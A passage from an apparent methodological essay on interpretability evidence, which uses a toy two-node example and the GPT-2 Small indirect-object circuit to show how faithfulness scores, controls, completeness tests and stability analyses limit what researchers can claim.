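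Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't prove a direction false. The result with random MLP weights is harder to dismiss because it is a matched null. For the MLP layer, the evidence supports the claim that patching this direction can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses it.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Even when every measurement is accurate, the evidence sometimes fits more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it (A = X and B = X), and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

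A researcher looks for the circuit by ablation, setting every node outside the candidate circuit to 0. The output still equals X when only A or only B is left, so {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have perfect sufficiency scores. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B}, the full mechanism, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged. Measuring necessity works even less well, because removing either node alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

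Different interventions will help, but more data won't. The table shows how often each circuit mispredicts the model's output if X is 0 half the time.

| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A set to 1 | A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| {A} | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {B} | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When A is set to 1, the model always outputs 1. The circuit {B} omits A and predicts X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. When A is set to 0, the model still outputs X through B, while the circuit {A} predicts 0. Only the circuit {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every case.

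Adding an intervention can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. We knew which interventions to add here because we built the model. In a large network, backup routes may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them. Until someone finds those interventions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of circuits that fit, not just the one the search happened to return.

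### Usefulness, true mechanisms and stated assumptions

Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter, partly because they want different things from an explanation.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task, and editing facts in a model is a good case for them. Makelov and colleagues show that a well-known method for making a model say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is nearly equivalent to activating a dormant pathway. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to say "Rome". But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the layer that was changed. Dormant pathways would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

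Pragmatists' tests of usefulness need controls as much as any other test does. If random dictionaries do nearly as well as a trained sparse autoencoder on some task, success at the task isn't a reason to trust the trained features. A tool's usefulness on one model or kind of input is also weak evidence that it will be useful on another, unless we know why it works.

Realists hold that the network carries out a particular algorithm and want to know which one. They can fairly say that many safety questions depend on the answer, since a model that refuses a harmful request for one reason may behave differently in future from a model that refuses for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and a high score for one candidate doesn't rule out high scores for its rivals. Realists can accept this argument for better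 interventions without giving up their aim.

A third group asks researchers to state their assumptions and predictions before they see the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which itself leans towards pragmatism, asks them to state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* adds that they should specify a consequence test before scoring it. Researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred answer, and they can change their plans later, as the second paper did. Stating predictions in advance is also poorly suited to exploratory work, which aims to find ideas worth testing. The answer to the first two objections is that readers can see what was chosen and changed and can redo the calculations, as with the drop from 45% to 31%.

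The third position seems the best default, because it is compatible with either of the others and takes little extra work. A pragmatist can predict how well a tool will perform on a new task, and a realist can predict the result of an intervention for which two algorithms imply different outcomes.

### What the results allow a researcher to say

The wording on the right assumes that the sample was large enough and that the researcher names the model and the kind of data.

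| Pattern of results | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The score survives changes that shouldn't matter, and nobody has tested changes that should | "The score is stable under these changes." |
| A probe beats shuffled labels, and nobody has tried random networks | "The activations are related to the labels." |
| A probe beats matched random networks | "Training made this property easier to read from this layer." |
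| No effect, and no working positive control | "We found no effect and don't know how large an effect we could have missed." |
| No effect, and positive controls detected down to a known size | "Any effect of this kind is probably smaller than that size." |
| Several measures agree but share their data, judge or interventions | "The result doesn't depend on which of these formulas we use." |
| Measures that could fail in different ways agree, and matched comparisons rule out length and accuracy | "These measures share a target, and it isn't length or accuracy." |
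| A flexible map fits an algorithm to the trained network and to a random one | "This kind of map can fit this algorithm." |
| Patching a direction changes the output, and does so with random weights too | "We can influence the output through this direction." |
| Removing a feature harms predictions of its word, and removing matched features doesn't | "This feature contributes specifically to predicting this word." |
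| Several circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well | "Each of these circuits is sufficient, and our interventions don't favour one." |
| Controls pass, and one candidate alone survives interventions chosen in advance to separate it from its rivals | "On these inputs, the model uses this mechanism and not the alternatives we tested." |

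## The checks applied to one published circuit

GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that a circuit of 26 of these heads identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model, so it is a good case for going through the checks in order.

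### The task, the steps and the score

GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference here is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as the other, and GPT-2 preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, so its prompts or its definition of a correct answer must have been different.

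Wang and colleagues claim that the heads work in three steps:

1. Three duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four induction heads and two previous token heads provide the same information by another route.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

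The other ten heads are two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers, which take over if the name movers are removed.

To score the circuit, the team replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average activity on sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name was repeated. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

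The 26 heads didn't produce this score alone, because the team left all the MLP layers intact. The model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed. A table in the paper's appendix implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the complete circuit, which would be 74% of the full model's. The two scores might differ because they came from different samples of sentences.

### Predictions about the steps

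The best evidence for the claimed steps comes from other experiments in the same paper. If the S-inhibition heads' outputs determine which name later heads avoid, replacing them with outputs that carry the wrong information should make the model choose John. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with those the same heads produced on altered sentences. They found that the heads carry two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The table shows the logit difference for each combination.

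| Name signal | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals made the model favor John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary. In an invariance test, substituting outputs from sentences with longer openings, but the same distance between the two "John"s, left the logit difference at 3.57, as expected.

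The steps also predict that the model will make more errors if "Mary" appears twice. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated John as more likely than Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. The team concede that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result is stronger evidence that the model detects repeated names than that these particular heads are involved.

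### Changes to the scoring procedure

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in different ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overwrite connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Overwrite with activity from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
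| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than for sentences that name the giver second |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last change is to the arithmetic and requires no new runs of the model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.25 = 78%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50% and 300%, gives 175%. When the full model barely prefers either name, the denominator is close to zero, and some of these sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

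Some of the other changes alter the target property, so they should affect the score. Miller and colleagues point out that overwriting heads with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next. A circuit tested that way must include the components that determine that the output should be a name. Overwriting with averages supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need those components. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task.

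That defence doesn't cover everything in the table. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections and token positions, so the version of the test that overwrites connections and distinguishes positions fits their claim best. That version's median score was well over 100%, which is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit typically prefers Mary more strongly than the model does. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the 87% is an average and doesn't describe a typical sentence.

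The circuit's size also depends on the chosen score. In one model tested by *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated method needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% on this task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%.

### Random circuits and a simpler rival

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used random circuits as the negative control. They built each circuit by joining random paths from the model's input to its output, and used 100 for each comparison. The published circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than the random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the model's connections.

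Outperforming random circuits rules out luck, but it is an easy test to pass. A three-step mechanism fails if any step is missing, so a random circuit can contain most of the model and still perform badly.

Wang and colleagues had used a harder comparison, a hand-picked circuit of 13 heads with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, so the simpler circuit scores better on the headline measure.

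They preferred the larger one because of a test they call completeness. Removing all three name movers lowers the model's logit difference by only 5%, since the backups take over, and a circuit without backups can't reproduce that. The test removes a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, and the 13-head circuit did badly. But when the team searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, they found incompleteness scores of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit and similarly large ones for the smaller circuit. A search for the worst case will find some fault in any imperfect circuit, but 3.09 is most of the original logit difference of 3.56. The full model must contain something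 important that the circuit leaves out.

### Formal tests and known answers

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the circuit has three properties that an ideal circuit would have. It failed all three tests.

| Test | An ideal circuit | The indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beats the full model on about half of the sentences | Beats it on 24% |
| Independence | Leaves behind a model whose scores are unrelated to the original's | Some relation remains (p = 0.01) |
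| Minimality | Has no connections to spare | Can lose about 20% of them with little effect |

The positive controls were two networks compiled from programs, and both passed the tests. They were guaranteed to pass the equivalence test, because a compiled circuit's output is identical to its network's.

These failures differ in importance. The independence test detects any leftover relation, however weak, so failing it doesn't show how much of the task is done outside the circuit. Equivalence is a demanding standard for a circuit that was already reported to lose 13% of the logit difference. The spare connections are a more practical problem, because by this measure some of the published diagram is unnecessary.

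In a test of necessity, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size, as it should. Surprisingly, it also did more damage than removing the whole model when the team replaced the removed activity with activity from a sentence with other names. This didn't happen when they replaced it with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

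Miller and colleagues tested three automated search methods on compiled networks. All three recovered the known circuit perfectly, as long as the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search. The kind of ablation affects which connections belong to the circuit. One connection, for example, carried only token positions. Overwriting it with zeros changes the output, but overwriting it with activity from another text does not, because the positions are the same in both texts.

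None of these checks tests the search that produced the 26 heads, which relied on a good deal of human judgement. A positive control would be to run the same search on a network with a known indirect-object circuit that includes planted backup heads. This would show whether the search finds the circuit's heads, including the backups, and leaves out the rest.

### Agreement between methods

Wang and colleagues found the heads mainly by path patching, which replaces what one head sends to another with what it would have sent for different names. They also examined the weights by simulating a name mover attending fully to a name. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Because patching and weight analysis can go wrong in different ways, their agreement is convergent evidence about what the name movers do. It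 doesn't show that the list of 26 heads is right, since the team examined the weights of heads that patching had already picked out.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* assesses the circuit against a long list of criteria and includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The other task in the matrix, greater-than, is to complete a sentence with a year later than the one the sentence mentions.

| | Indirect object, patching | Indirect object, weights | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, weights |
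|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, patching | – | | | |
| Indirect object, weights | about 0.61 | – | | |
| Greater-than, patching | ? | ? | – | |
| Greater-than, weights | ? | ? | ? | – |

Five of the six values are missing. The site lists the sixth, 0.61, as an estimate, without showing how it was obtained. It is a Jaccard index, the number of heads that both methods select divided by the number that either selects. If each method had selected 26 heads, an index of 0.61 would mean that they shared about 20. Two random selections of that size would share about five, for an index of 0.10. So 0.61 would be good agreement if it were a measured value rather than an estimate.

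Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* proposes filling the matrix by correlating the head rankings from weights, patching and attribution patching, and counts a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of patching, so agreement between those two would be weak evidence of convergent validity. The fixed threshold also doesn't account for the rankings' reliability, which limits how high their correlation can be. Campbell and Fiske's four conditions are enough to judge the completed matrix, without the extra ordering that the project adds.

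Independent confirmation is getting harder to obtain, because an AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may be repeating published descriptions of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, its classes of heads and some of their locations.

### Effects on other tasks

Discriminant evidence is the weakest part of the case. Mechanistic Validity includes a second table for the effects of removing each of three circuits on four tasks, but eleven of its twelve cells contain question marks. If removing the 26 heads damaged subject-verb agreement as badly as it damaged this task, the heads would be serving language processing in general, and the circuit's name would be misleading.

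The twelfth cell is wrong. It gives 87% as the loss from removing the circuit, when 87% is what remains after removing the other heads. The assessment contains other mistakes:

- It credits the original paper with a random baseline of equal size. That paper used the hand-picked circuit, and the random ones came later, from Shi and colleagues.
- It says that removing one name mover, head 9.9, lowers the logit difference by about 1.2. The original paper's table shows a fall of 0.36 when that head is removed from the circuit.
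- It says that nobody directly tested the link from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues tested it by path patching.

Its overall verdict, "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported", is still reasonable, and so is its complaint about the empty cells.

The original paper contains one relevant result. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token, and the negative name movers worked against the correct prediction, as they do in the original task. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads have a wider role. The heads probably copy tokens in many contexts, including when the model has to find the indirect object.

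### Stability and confidence bounds

The 87% came without a margin of error, and the list of heads came without any measure of how much it would change with other sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the second problem using an automated search on three models and three tasks, including this one. They measured the overlap between circuits from repeated searches with the Jaccard index:

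| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Share of answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. This may be partly because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The paraphrase row also leaves out one of the three tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

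Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the effects of single connections. When measured exactly in GPT-2 Small, these effects varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half their average. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.5/√100, or 5% of the average. But a search uses a cutoff to decide which connections to include, so even this small error can move many borderline connections across it. The fast approximation used in most searches adds more noise.

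They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Their own circuits fell well short on average, although overlap was higher in GPT-2 Small than in the larger models. These figures don't apply to the 26 heads, which people selected by hand. The instability also doesn't prove that several equally good circuits exist, because sampling noise could produce it too.

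Two papers from 2026 offer guarantees. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search on 1,000 random subsamples of the prompts and keep only the connections that it selects consistently. If each prompt has a probability p of being left out, and a connection must appear in more than a share τ of the searches, then its place in the circuit is guaranteed to survive r changes to the prompt set, where

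r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, deleting or replacing any five prompts would not change which connections belong to the circuit. The guarantee does not cover how faithful the circuit is. On the indirect-object task, the method matched the ordinary search's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts confidence bounds on a score. The bounds hold even if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. To compute the score, the researcher runs the model on a sentence with the wrong names, copies in the circuit's activity from the right sentence, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 2,000 tests, 13 heads scored 0.972 and three name movers scored 0.964, each with a margin of about 0.005.

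These precise numbers are weak evidence about the three steps. A name mover's output on the right sentence already contains "Mary", so copying it across restores the answer whether or not the earlier heads do what Wang and colleagues claim. The score also can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show any overshoot. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate and can't establish whether the metric captures the true mechanism. The 87% still needs an interval, which would take only a few hours of resampling to compute.

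### What can be claimed

The evidence supports the claim that, on template sentences with two names, these 26 heads and the MLP layers together account for most of GPT-2 Small's average preference for the indirect object. It also supports the claim that some of these heads detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The signal-reversal experiment is better evidence for the second claim than the 87% figure is. The evidence doesn't support calling the circuit complete or minimal, or saying that its heads are specific to this task.

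Three experiments would do most to change that wording.

- **Remove the 26 heads and measure other tasks.** Subject-verb agreement, factual recall and repeated random tokens would be good choices, with equally active heads from outside the circuit as a control. If only the indirect-object task suffers, the circuit deserves its name. If they all suffer, the claim should be about general machinery for copying tokens.
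- **Rank all 144 heads again without using the published list.** Researchers would do this by patching and by weights, for this task and for greater-than, on at least 100 resamples of the prompts. This would fill the matrix and supply the reliabilities needed to read it.
- **Find what the circuit leaves out.** Starting from the sets with the worst incompleteness scores, researchers could add outside heads until the circuit and the model agree again, then run a fresh search for new failures. If a few extra heads are enough, the claim of completeness could be revived. If each search turns up more, the model probably has no sharp boundary between heads that do this task and heads that don't.
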